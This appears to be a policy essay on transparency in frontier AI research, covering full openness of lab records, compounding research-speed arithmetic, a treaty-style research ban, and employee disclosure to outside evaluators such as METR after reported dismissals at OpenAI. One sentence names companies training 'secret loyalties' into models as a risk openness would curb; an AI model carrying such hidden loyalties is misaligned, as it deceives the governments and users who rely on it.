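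If outsiders knew how much compute each project used, how many experiments failed and which ideas came from AI, they could measure acceleration directly. If they could also rerun an old recipe beside a new one, they could settle most disputes about how much of the improvement came from better methods.

Cotra supports the idea because scientists would no longer have to guess in advance which facts will matter, or wait months for a company to approve a conversation. Rules would also be easier to enforce. Officials could look at what a company was doing, and researchers at competing companies, who have the most relevant expertise and a strong incentive to report violations, could point them out as they happened. Openness would also make it harder for a company to train secret loyalties into models that governments and armed forces might come to depend on.

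She also acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system, built on outside auditing, is more likely.

Openness could speed up the whole field, not only the companies that are behind. Suppose two companies each make four discoveries a year, and each discovery raises the pace of research by 10%. If they keep their discoveries secret, each company ends the year working 1.46 times as fast as it began (1.1⁴). If they share everything and no two discoveries are the same, both end the year working 2.14 times as fast (1.1⁸). If half of each company's discoveries duplicate the other's, the figure is 1.77 (1.1⁶). Companies might invest less in research if they couldn't keep the results secret, but that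 would take time to slow progress, while existing secrets would spread at once.

*Plan A* answers this objection by combining openness with the power to ban a dangerous line of research. If the countries can stop work they consider too fast, it matters much less that everyone knows how to do it. But if the agreement collapses after the companies have opened their records, nobody can make the methods secret again, and more developers will be able to race than before.

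### Disclosure by staff

Employees can correct a misleading public account without waiting for their company or a regulator. But they usually see only part of the evidence, and may have to break a confidentiality agreement to share it.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

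The three researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, even though doing so was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three also said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from openly disagreeing about safety.

The two accounts conflict about OpenAI's motive, but less clearly about what happened. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company hasn't cleared, or a company can apply a vague confidentiality rule much more strictly to a critic than to anyone else. The public record doesn't show what information reached METR or what OpenAI's rules said about it, so outsiders can't tell which occurred. There is also no indication that a competitor obtained the information.

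The law offers limited help in such a case. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a substantial danger or a violation to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who gives METR an honest answer may have to rely on the employer's own rules for protection.

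Outside evaluators depend on what staff are willing to tell them. At Anthropic, for example, METR learned from interviews that researchers disagreed about what had caused the acceleration. Employees who fear for their jobs are more likely to repeat the company's official view. A company can reduce that fear by letting staff speak freely to an evaluator bound by confidentiality, and by using its right to redact only when the evaluator wants to publish.
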